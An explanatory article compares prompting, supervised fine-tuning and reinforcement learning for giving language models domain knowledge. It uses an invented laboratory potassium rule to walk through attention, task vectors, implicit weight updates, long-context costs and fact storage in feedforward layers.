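# Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to give a language model domain knowledge

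## What domain knowledge is and the three ways to supply it

A large language model is a program that predicts what text is likely to follow its input. Developers first train it on a very large, mixed collection of writing, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model broad but uneven knowledge of many subjects. Specialised work usually needs more. For example, a hospital laboratory has its own limits for repeating a test and a law firm has its own way of drafting a lease, and little of this appears in public text. Domain knowledge is the set of facts, rules, procedures and standards of judgement that a specialised task needs and a general model may lack. In their survey *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish expertise in one field from general knowledge that applies across many.

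Developers have three main ways to supply domain knowledge. Prompting puts the knowledge into the text the model receives along with a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model itself by training it further on questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) also changes the model, but the developer scores the model's own answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

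### From a context to the next word

A model's context is the text available to it while it produces an answer. A program cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large tables of numbers and mixes in information from other positions in the text. The numbers in those tables are the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

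After the last layer, the model has one score for every token in its vocabulary. The program turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "repeat", "report" and "discard", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks one token, usually at random in those proportions, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation for the next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

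Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Once the model is in use, the weights stay fixed, so the probabilities depend only on the context and the weights. Changing the model's answers therefore requires changing one or the other.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights, with nothing supplied in the context, and a test of it is called closed-book. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compare a model relying on its weights to a student who studied the textbook before an exam and has to remember it, and a model given the information in context to a student who has the textbook only during the exam. They count a model as knowing a fact if it answers questions about the fact accurately and consistently, and can tell true statements about it from false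 ones. They measure this by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and treat any score above random guessing as some knowledge. They admit the measure is imperfect, because a model that reasons well can make educated guesses. Even models they had not trained further beat chance on questions about news events from after the end of their training data.

### Four kinds of knowledge and one invented rule

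A laboratory that measures potassium in blood needs all four kinds of domain knowledge. One fact it needs is that blood cells hold far more potassium than the fluid around them and leak it as a sample stands, so an old sample can give a falsely high result. The procedure for repeating a test is to check the label and the time of drawing, inspect the sample, rerun it, and record both values. Writing the comment that goes to the doctor with a doubtful result requires a standard of judgement. A good comment warns that the value may be false without implying that the doctor can ignore it, and two experienced biochemists might well grade the same comment differently.

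The remaining kind, a rule, will serve as the running example. It is invented, so no model can have met it in pretraining:

> A potassium result above 6.1 from a sample older than four hours must be repeated before it is reported.

The figure is in millimoles per litre, and both conditions must hold for a repeat to be needed. A result of 6.4 from a five-hour-old sample needs a repeat, but 6.4 at three hours and 5.8 at six hours can be reported without one. A model that has learned only "high potassium means repeat" will get the first case right and the second wrong, so the rule is a useful test of what a model has learned.

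### The rule as a prompt, as a training example and as a reward

A prompt for this rule might look like this:

> The laboratory's rule is to repeat any potassium result above 6.1 before reporting it if the sample is more than four hours old. A nurse drew this sample at 07:00. At 12:30 the analyser gave a potassium of 6.4. What should the technician do with the result?

Call the question x, the added text c, a possible answer y and the weights θ. Without the rule, the model draws its answer from p(y | x; θ), the probability of each answer given the question. With the rule in front of it, the model draws from

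p(y | x, c; θ).

Statisticians call this conditioning on c. The weights are the same in both expressions, so deleting the first sentence of the prompt restores the model's original behavior.

The added text can be an instruction, a set of solved examples or a document. If the rule is in a 400-page manual, a search program can find the relevant page and paste it in, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In the version that Ovadia and colleagues used, a second model converts the question and each passage of the source text into lists of numbers, and picks the passages whose lists most closely match the question's. Retrieval adds a new way to fail, since the search may return the wrong page. It still belongs under prompting because it, too, changes c and leaves θ alone. Song and colleagues treat retrieval and prompt-writing as separate approaches, on the ground that a prompt only draws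 out knowledge the model already has. That seems too narrow, because the prompt above supplies a rule that exists nowhere else.

For SFT, the developer writes pairs. The question is the same one without its first sentence, and the target answer could be: "Repeat the test before reporting. The result is above 6.1 and the sample is five and a half hours old." A useful training set would hold many such pairs, with different numbers and wording, and would include cases where the right answer is to report at once. Training then adjusts θ to

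minimise −log p(y | x; θ), averaged over the given pairs (x, y).

The negative logarithm penalizes the model more heavily the less probability it gives the target answer. The penalty is about 3.9 at a probability of 0.02, 0.7 at 0.5, and zero at 1. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as imitation of an expert, with the weakness that the result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

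Continued pretraining is similar to supervised fine-tuning, but the developer trains the model on the laboratory manual itself instead of question-and-answer pairs, applying the same penalty to every token of the text. Ovadia and colleagues note that this usually requires much smaller adjustments per step than the original pretraining, because large ones can erase what the model already knew.

For RL the developer supplies the question and a way of scoring answers, but no target answer. Here a few lines of code would do. They read off the potassium value and the age of the sample, work out whether the rule calls for a repeat, and compare this with the decision in the model's answer:

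r(x, y) = 1 if the decision in y is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

The model produces an answer, called a rollout, usually several for each question, and training adjusts θ to

maximise the average of r(x, y), where the model itself draws each y from p(y | x; θ).

If three rollouts in ten reach the right decision, the average reward is 0.3, and training tries to raise it. A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the rollout against a known solution. The comment to the doctor can't be checked this way, so a person or another model would have to grade each rollout against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "mentions the age of the sample".

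In this set-up the rule is in the scoring code and the model never receives it as text, so it can learn about 6.1 and four hours only through the scores. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of training experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a rough estimate of how much information this provides compared with supervised training. Supervised training provides information in proportion to the number of tokens in the target, whereas a right-or-wrong score provides about one bit per rollout. A target answer that mentions 6.1 states the threshold directly. The model can tell a threshold of 6.1 from one of 6.3 by reward alone only if it gets questions about old samples with values between the two.

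### On-policy data, KL divergence, pass@k and LoRA

Four technical terms recur in almost every experiment that compares these methods.

In RL, the model that produces the answers is called the "policy". Training is on-policy when it uses text that the current model wrote, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere. For example, a senior biochemist's written answers to questions about potassium are off-policy data, while eight attempts by the model at one of those questions are on-policy data. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are made in positions a novice will rarely reach. It compares on-policy RL to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. SFT usually uses off-policy data and RL usually uses on-policy data, but neither has to. A developer can use the model's own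 correct answers as SFT targets, and experimenters do this to find out whether an effect comes from the source of the data or from the training objective.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same answers, KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum over all answers of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)), and it is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose that the original model, asked about an old sample with a high result, answers "report" 90% of the time and "repeat" 10% of the time, and that after some training it gives each answer half the time. KL(original ‖ trained) is then about 0.37, while KL(trained ‖ original) is about 0.51. Researchers use both. RL training often subtracts a penalty proportional to KL(trained ‖ original) from the reward, to stop the model from drifting too far in pursuit of a high score. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld,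 Pari and Agrawal (2025) use KL(original ‖ trained) to predict how much a model forgets.

Because a model samples its answers at random, one try can understate what it is able to produce. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it: sample n answers, count the s correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them,

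pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Say a developer asks a model, closed-book, to state the laboratory's potassium threshold and time limit, and two of ten answers are right. Pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78. In the work of Chen and colleagues, a model trained on computer code solved 28.8% of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The measure is only informative where a lucky guess is unlikely. On a two-way choice between "repeat" and "report", almost any model will hit the right answer somewhere in ten tries.

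LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to carry out either SFT or RL while training far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps each original table of weights, W₀, frozen and adds to it the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model calculates with W₀ + BA. In GPT-3 a single table can measure 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, B is four columns wide and A is four rows deep, and together they hold about 98,000 numbers. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes this way, although running the model still requires the original weights.

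The small size of a LoRA addition can limit how much knowledge it holds. *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized SFT datasets but fell behind once the dataset exceeded the capacity of the added weights. In RL on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The one-bit argument is consistent with that result. At one bit per rollout, about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each yield some 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 addition to the model used has three million weights.

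### From few-shot prompting to the dispute over what training adds

Before 2020, the standard way to fit a language model to a task was to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could often perform a task from a few dozen examples in its context, with no change to its weights, which they called few-shot learning. On TriviaQA, a closed-book quiz, its accuracy rose from 64.3% with an instruction alone to 71.2% with solved examples in the prompt. Because those examples answered other questions, they mainly clarified the task, and the facts came from the weights. The prompt had little room for new facts, since GPT-3's context held only 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text.

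Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI took the next step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3 and ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts, some from users and some written by hired labellers, who also wrote the demonstrations. SFT on written instructions and good responses to them is called instruction tuning. The labellers then ranked alternative answers to a further 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. They used its predictions as the reward in RL, with a KL penalty to keep the language model near its SFT starting point. Labellers preferred the result to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people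 asked, though it presumably did not know more than GPT-3.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the same point with two models that both have the relevant fact. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a model fresh from pretraining answers George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. A model that has also been through the later training stages names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

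By 2023 this had become a general view. Ovadia and colleagues wrote that instruction tuning does not necessarily teach a model new knowledge, and that RL methods likewise affect the quality and expected behaviour of responses more than breadth of knowledge. They drew this from earlier studies and did not test it. Their own experiments compared retrieval with continued pretraining, and retrieval did better. They left SFT on question-and-answer pairs and RL for others to try. Most of the evidence for the view also came from training data like Ouyang's, which was meant to demonstrate helpful behaviour. A dataset full of potassium cases might not have the same effect.

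Later work has tested this view in several ways, with mixed results so far. For RL, much of the debate relies on pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that, given enough samples, the original model could already produce every line of reasoning found in the RL-trained models it examined. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), however, reports gains over the original models in both pass@1 and pass@256. Its method adds guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems before RL, so some of the new ability may have come from the teacher. Both studies concern reasoning, which a model can often piece together from what it already has, unlike an arbitrary fact such as a threshold of 6.1.

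## How knowledge in the prompt works

A prompt does not change the model's weights, so its contents can only take effect during the computation that produces the answer. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every step of that computation, but researchers still disagree about how it amounts to learning a task, especially when the prompt gives solved examples without stating the rule.

### From the rule to the answer

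The potassium prompt contains the rule, the draw time (07:00), the test time (12:30) and the result (6.4). Each token has a list of numbers, called its activations, that changes from layer to layer. The threshold of 6.1 starts out in the activations at an earlier position than the last one in the prompt, where the answer forms. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions.

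A layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. From the activations at every position, a head computes three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the last position, it compares that position's query with the key at each position i, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This gives a score s_i. The head then turns the scores into shares by the same formula that gives the probabilities of the next token,

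a_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j),

and outputs the average of the values, counting each in proportion to its share. A high score for "6.1" therefore copies information about the threshold to the place where the model needs it.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, split a head's output into two parts:

u = w·u′ + b.

In this identity, which is exact for every input, u′ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the added text, w is the share of attention left for everything else, and b is what the head copies from the added text. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the rule, its output is 0.3 times what it would be without the rule, plus the rule's contribution.

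No one has traced this prompt through a model, because the rule is invented, but the process probably goes something like this. At the position of "6.4", heads bring in information from "above 6.1", and at "12:30" they bring in "07:00" and "four hours". After attention, each layer runs every position separately through a feedforward network, which consists of a few more tables of weights. These networks can compute that 6.4 is above the threshold and that the sample is too old. Heads in later layers collect both results at the last position, where "repeat" ends up with a higher score than "report". The answer is easier to compute if the model first writes "The sample is five and a half hours old", because later positions can attend to those words.

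While the model answers, the program running it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory to avoid computing them again. Clearing the context deletes them, and nothing remains of a rule given in the prompt. Attention makes the rule available but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it when it contradicts the model's training.

### Induction heads

In a text that contains the sequence A B C A B, the natural guess for the next token is C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes two attention heads that together produce this guess. A head in an early layer copies the identity of each token to the next position, so the position of C holds the information "comes after B". At the final B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, has a query that matches this information, so it attends to C and makes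 C more probable. The same mechanism would let a model complete "form K-" with "17" if the laboratory's prompt had mentioned form K-17 earlier.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that induction heads form within a short window of training, during which models also get much better at using their context. No scheduled change in the training settings explained the timing. After the window, the models were worse at predicting a token when an earlier phrase recurred with a different ending, as one would expect from a mechanism that copies the earlier ending. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that in a larger model, Llama-3-8B, stopping 1% of the induction heads from attending in their usual pattern lowered accuracy about as much as disabling those heads altogether.

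However, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that earlier work treated two different abilities as one. The 2022 paper measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt also measured accuracy on a new question after ten solved examples, in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They disabled heads by replacing each one's output with its average. Induction heads mattered mainly for predicting later tokens. Accuracy after examples depended mostly on other heads, called function-vector heads, which carry information about what the task is. Some heads belong to both groups. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with over a billion weights reduced accuracy about as much as disabling heads at random.

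Kapl, Maile and colleagues found the same division in three models of about 3 billion weights, two of which they had built in unusual ways (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, 2026). So induction heads probably help most when an answer must reproduce a code or phrase exactly, and they are probably a poor explanation of how a model learns a task from examples.

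### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, so that the activations could not contain the answer, and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last arrow. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and inserted the recorded activations at the same place. Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples gave, compared with 10–20% for the question without examples.

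Hendel and colleagues named the recording a task vector. It works as a direction in the activations, and pushing them in that direction makes the model do a particular task, such as naming colours or translating. The vector can override the examples in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense and the researchers inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traced a similar vector to particular attention heads, which attend most strongly to the outputs in the examples, such as "Red" and "Green".

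Most of these tasks drew on knowledge the model already had, such as the colour of a lime, and every answer was a single token. The vector may only select an ability learned in pretraining. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like one blended example, which limits what it can carry. They tested mappings that run in both directions, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase to lowercase. With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-7B got them all right. With a task vector, it scored 55% because it produced the correct letter but chose the case almost at random.

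The potassium rule poses a similar difficulty because the right answer for a result of 6.4 depends on the age of the sample. Xiong and colleagues say that fixed vectors fail on tasks that need several steps of reasoning about the input. Their method stores w and b for heads throughout the model, so the stored effect varies with the question. It came closer to the accuracy achieved with real examples.

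### The implicit weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe a prompt's effect as if it were a change to the weights. Let x be the last token of the prompt, C everything before it, and Y the part of C that states the rule, so that C∖Y is the prompt with the rule removed. A(C, x) is the list of numbers that attention produces at the last position when the rule is present, and A(C∖Y, x) is the list when it is absent. The difference between them,

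δA_x(Y) = A(C, x) − A(C∖Y, x),

measures what the rule contributed. The feedforward network then multiplies the list by a table of weights W. Dherin and colleagues prove that the model would produce the same output without the rule if someone added this table to W:

Δ_xW(Y) = (W δA_x(Y)) A(C∖Y, x)ᵀ / ‖A(C∖Y, x)‖².

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of the entries.

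For example, suppose attention gives (1, 1) without the rule and (1, 3) with it, so the difference is (0, 2). Let the rows of W be (1, 2) and (0, 1). Multiplying W by the difference gives (4, 2). Each row of the update is one of these two numbers times (1, 1), divided by 2, which is the sum of the squares of the entries in (1, 1). The update therefore has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and adding it to W gives the rows (3, 4) and (1, 2). The updated W times (1, 1) is (7, 3), the same as the original W times (1, 3). Both rows of the update are multiples of (1, 1), so the update has rank 1. A rank-1 LoRA addition has the same form.

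The model never makes this change to W. The computer multiplies the original W by (1, 3). Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because it belongs to a different calculation that would have given the same result. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a model has before training, so it can't by itself explain why trained models learn from examples and untrained ones don't. The evidence that the update is related to learning comes from small models trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples. In those models, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the weight changes from fine-tuning on the same examples.

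The update depends on x, so if a developer computes it once, saves it and throws away the prompt, it may not work for other questions. For example, if a different question makes attention produce (1, −1), multiplying that by the update above gives zero, so the update has no effect. Dherin and colleagues fitted a single compromise update to as many as 100 questions, and it worked well in a one-layer model. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tests a fixed update based on the formula in a real language model. The update scored 12.8% on six simple tasks, such as naming capitals and doubling numbers, compared with 89.3% for 16 examples in the prompt. Skianis and Likas tuned it only lightly and say that a better version may exist. A rank-1 update that they trained in the ordinary way on the same examples reached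 88.2%, so rank 1 was enough for these tasks, and the fixed update scored poorly because of how they had built it.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extends the July result, which covered only the last token and the first layer, to every position and every layer. It also allows for two standard features of real models, skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the activations). These features require a second implicit change, to the constants that the feedforward network adds at the end. The proof covers one step of generation, so a twenty-token answer needs a new set of updates at each step. Innocenti and Achour checked the result on a five-layer model doing the same kind of line-fitting and left language models for later work.

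### Instructions, examples, documents and retrieved passages

An instruction is the best way to convey a rule that someone can state. One sentence can give the potassium threshold and the time limit exactly, and it covers cases that no example includes. The result can depend on the wording, and some developers use a program to search for better wording. Instructions convey standards of judgement less well. A model's response to "Warn the doctor without being dismissive" depends mostly on what it already takes those words to mean.

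Examples, by contrast, convey style well but exact thresholds poorly. Five good comments to doctors show the right length, tone and degree of caution. But if the technician reported a result of 5.8 from one old sample and repeated the test after a result of 6.4 from another, the threshold for repeating could be anywhere in between. Examples also show the model which task it is doing. The small model that Skianis and Likas used must have known many of the capitals, but it scored 0.3% when given only the question, usually because it copied the input back. Going from 16 examples to 32 added only 0.4 points.

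A whole document in the prompt can convey definitions, exceptions and the relations between rules. Suppose a laboratory's manual has a rule for repeating potassium tests, and page 212 exempts samples from the dialysis ward. If the prompt quotes only the rule, the model will call for needless repeats for those patients. Retrieving passages costs less than including the whole manual, and the laboratory can keep them current by replacing pages in the collection, but the retrieved passages may not include the exemption.

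Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) distinguish recall from pattern learning in *LEAPS*, a set of tests for long contexts. Recall means finding a fact in the context, such as 6.1 in the manual. Pattern learning means inferring a tendency from many observations, as a model would have to do to learn a biochemist's style from hundreds of old comments. Current models are much better at recall. On several pattern-learning tests, many models barely beat simple guessing strategies, although some of those tests involve forecasting markets, which is hard for anyone.

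### Missed passages, long contexts and many rules

Retrieval can fail before the model starts to answer. If the search returns the wrong page, 6.1 does not appear in the context, so attention cannot copy it. The model then answers from its general knowledge of potassium, and the answer may look reasonable. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reviews earlier work according to which retrieval from large collections is limited by the number of near misses rather than the size of the collection. The laboratory's near misses might be the rule for potassium in urine, or last year's edition of the manual with a threshold of 6.3. Retrieving ten pages instead of three makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also brings in more near misses.

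In Liu's own experiments, each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. One model with 1.5 billion weights still answered at least 96% of questions correctly when Liu surrounded the statement with up to 32,000 tokens of random words, numbers or repeated sentences. When Liu replaced this filler with similar statements about secret codes, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Most of the harm came from statements that gave a different code for the same word. In shorter contexts, across five models, accuracy was at least 97% with no such contradiction and between 25% and 52% with one or more.

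The formula for attention shares suggests why. Suppose the right statement has a score of 5 and each of a thousand filler tokens has a score of −3. The right statement then gets 75% of the attention. Adding another thousand filler tokens would reduce this to 60%, while adding a single rival with a score of 5 instead would reduce it to 43%. In Liu's measurements, the attention left on the right statement accounted for 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the model lost, and length accounted for 2–8%. This is a correlation, since Liu did not alter the attention directly, and the models were small. Still, it gives the laboratory good reason to delete the old edition of its manual before trying to shorten the new one.

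Length may matter more for other tasks. In the same study, padding exam questions with 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered one model's accuracy from 59% to 36%. Larger models have trouble with long texts too. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, and all three lost accuracy on contexts beyond 16,000 tokens. They were also worst at using evidence near the middle of the context, which is where a rule on page 200 of 400 would be.

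Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on contexts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At the longest setting, commercial models such as GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded, were close to perfect on recall. They did much worse at state tracking, or following a series of changes to reach a result. In one test, the model had to keep count of several piles of coins as someone added, removed and swapped them, and the commercial models often did no better than a simple guessing strategy. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code. A laboratory could avoid much of the problem by letting its model write a short program, at least for rules as precise as the potassium rule.

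Applying many rules together is closer to state tracking than to recall. If a model applied each rule correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all of twenty rules right only 67% of the time. Few direct measurements exist, but two studies of related tasks found similar declines. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) used a model to extract facts about hospital software, with a supporting quotation for each. The model wrongly spliced together 6% of quotations when it had one fact to report and 15% when it had four to seven. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested models on chains of 2 to 32 decisions, each dependent on earlier ones. Every doubling of the chain cut the odds of success by about a third, and padding the context with extra text did not significantly change that rate. On this evidence, a prompt that asks for one check at a time should be more reliable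 than one that asks for twenty at once.

### What a long prompt costs

The model has to process the prompt again for every new question. Suppose the 400-page manual has 500 tokens a page, the laboratory asks 1,000 questions a day, and the provider charges $2 per million tokens of input. Sending the whole manual each time costs

200,000 × 1,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $400 a day,

or $146,000 a year. Three retrieved pages would cost $3 a day. The rule alone, at about 40 tokens, would cost 8 cents.

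Because the manual is the same every time, the provider can save its keys and values and reuse them. If it charged a tenth of the usual price for saved tokens, the bill would fall to $40 a day. However, the manual's keys and values would take up about 26 gigabytes of memory in a model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. Every new token of the answer also has to attend to all 200,000 tokens. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the resulting gap in cost between long and short contexts at up to sevenfold for leading open-weight models, and notes that a flat price per token hides this from customers.

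The same paper reports that models lose little or no accuracy if they frequently condense their context. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found the opposite. Each doubling of the chain cut the odds of success by half with compressed contexts, compared with a third without compression. The difference may depend on what the compression removes. A summary of the manual that says "repeat high potassium results from old samples" would save many tokens but leave out the threshold and the time limit.

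## How supervised fine-tuning writes knowledge into the weights

A laboratory that fine-tunes its model can leave the manual out of the prompt and avoid the daily cost of sending it. But the laboratory has to prepare training data, and the model may not be able to use what it learns. A model can reproduce a sentence from its training data word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about it.

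### One training step on the potassium rule

The target answer to the earlier question about a potassium result of 6.4 is "Repeat the test before reporting. The result is above 6.1 and the sample is five and a half hours old." The training program joins the question and the target answer into one text and runs the model over it. At each position in the answer, the model predicts the next token from the question and the target tokens before it. The model doesn't write its own answer. Even if it would have started with "Report", the program supplies "Repeat" and goes on to the next token.

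The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability of the target token. Its gradient gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each score. For the target token's score the gradient is p − 1, and for any other token's score it is that token's own probability. Training moves the scores the opposite way, so it pushes the target up in proportion to 1 − p and every other token down in proportion to its probability. With some made-up starting probabilities, and treating "6.1" as a single token, three of the positions might look like this:

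| Target token | Probability | Loss | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Repeat" | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| "the" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| "6.1" | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The model can predict "the" from grammar, so training on that token changes the weights little. Nothing in the question suggests 6.1, so training on that token produces nearly the largest update possible. The updates shrink as the model learns the number.

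The program then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the loss, a procedure called backpropagation, and moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. For the last table of weights, W, which turns the activations h into scores, the simplest version of the change is

W_new = W + η (t − p) hᵀ.

Here p is the list of probabilities, t is a list with 1 for the target token and 0 for all others, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

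Suppose the only candidates are "6.1", "6.5" and "7.0", with probabilities of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04, and let h = (1, 2) and η = 0.1. The row of W for "6.1" gains 0.1 × 0.99 × (1, 2), or about (0.10, 0.20). When the model next processes the same text, the score for "6.1" is about 0.5 higher and the score for "6.5" is lower by about the same amount. The probability of "6.1" rises from 0.01 to 0.025. Like the implicit update from a prompt, the change to W has rank 1, but it stays in the weights.

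By the same formula, if another question produces activations h′, its score for "6.1" changes by η × 0.99 × (h · h′), where h · h′ is the sum of the products of matching entries. For h′ = (2, −1) the sum is zero, so the training step has no effect on that question, even if it is about the same rule. For h′ = (1, 1) the sum is 3, so "6.1" becomes more likely, even if the question is about sodium. What the model learns from one example therefore spreads to inputs with similar activations, whether or not the rule applies to them. This is why the training set includes varied wordings and report-at-once cases. In practice, a training step averages the changes over a batch of examples, adjusts all the layers, and usually rescales each change according to earlier ones.

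### Feedforward layers as key-value stores

Researchers have tried to find out which weights hold a fact. An influential early answer came from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out some constants, a feedforward layer with input x computes

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V,

where K and V are tables of weights and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Geva and colleagues called each row of K a key and the matching row of V a value. Multiplying the input by a key gives a number for how well they match, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to those numbers.

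"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and found the 25 passages that matched each key most strongly. Graduate students identified at least one pattern for every sampled key. One key in layer 13, for example, responded to text that ended with a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Keys in the lower layers mostly matched particular words, and keys in the upper layers mostly matched topics. Each layer combined many entries rather than retrieving a single fact. A typical input activated 10–50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it.

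In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which activations help GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recall individual facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". They added random noise to the model's input for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones made it more likely again. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring feedforward outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token.

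Meng and colleagues then wrote new facts into the model directly. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), picks one feedforward table W, finds the key k that the subject's name produces, and searches for a value v that leads the model to the new answer. It then adds

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

where C is a table that summarises the keys found in ordinary text. After the edit, the table returns exactly v for the key k, with as little disturbance as possible to what it returns for other keys.

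A successful ROME edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored, because an edit can evidently override a fact from somewhere else in the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the link between storage and editing on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gets right. If ROME worked because it edits the place where a fact is stored, edits to a layer should succeed most for the facts that the noise experiment locates there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between edit success and the noise experiment's results was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and knowing where each fact seemed to be stored added only 0.1 percentage points.

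Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, studied facts that fine-tuning had added, which is closer to the laboratory's situation. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 invented sets of film facts, such as which actors starred together. They then ran each original model but swapped in the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them at every other token instead restored almost none of it. In Gemma and Llama 3, the most important parts at the last token were the feedforward networks of the later layers and the attention output table, which converts what the attention heads have collected into a change in the activations.

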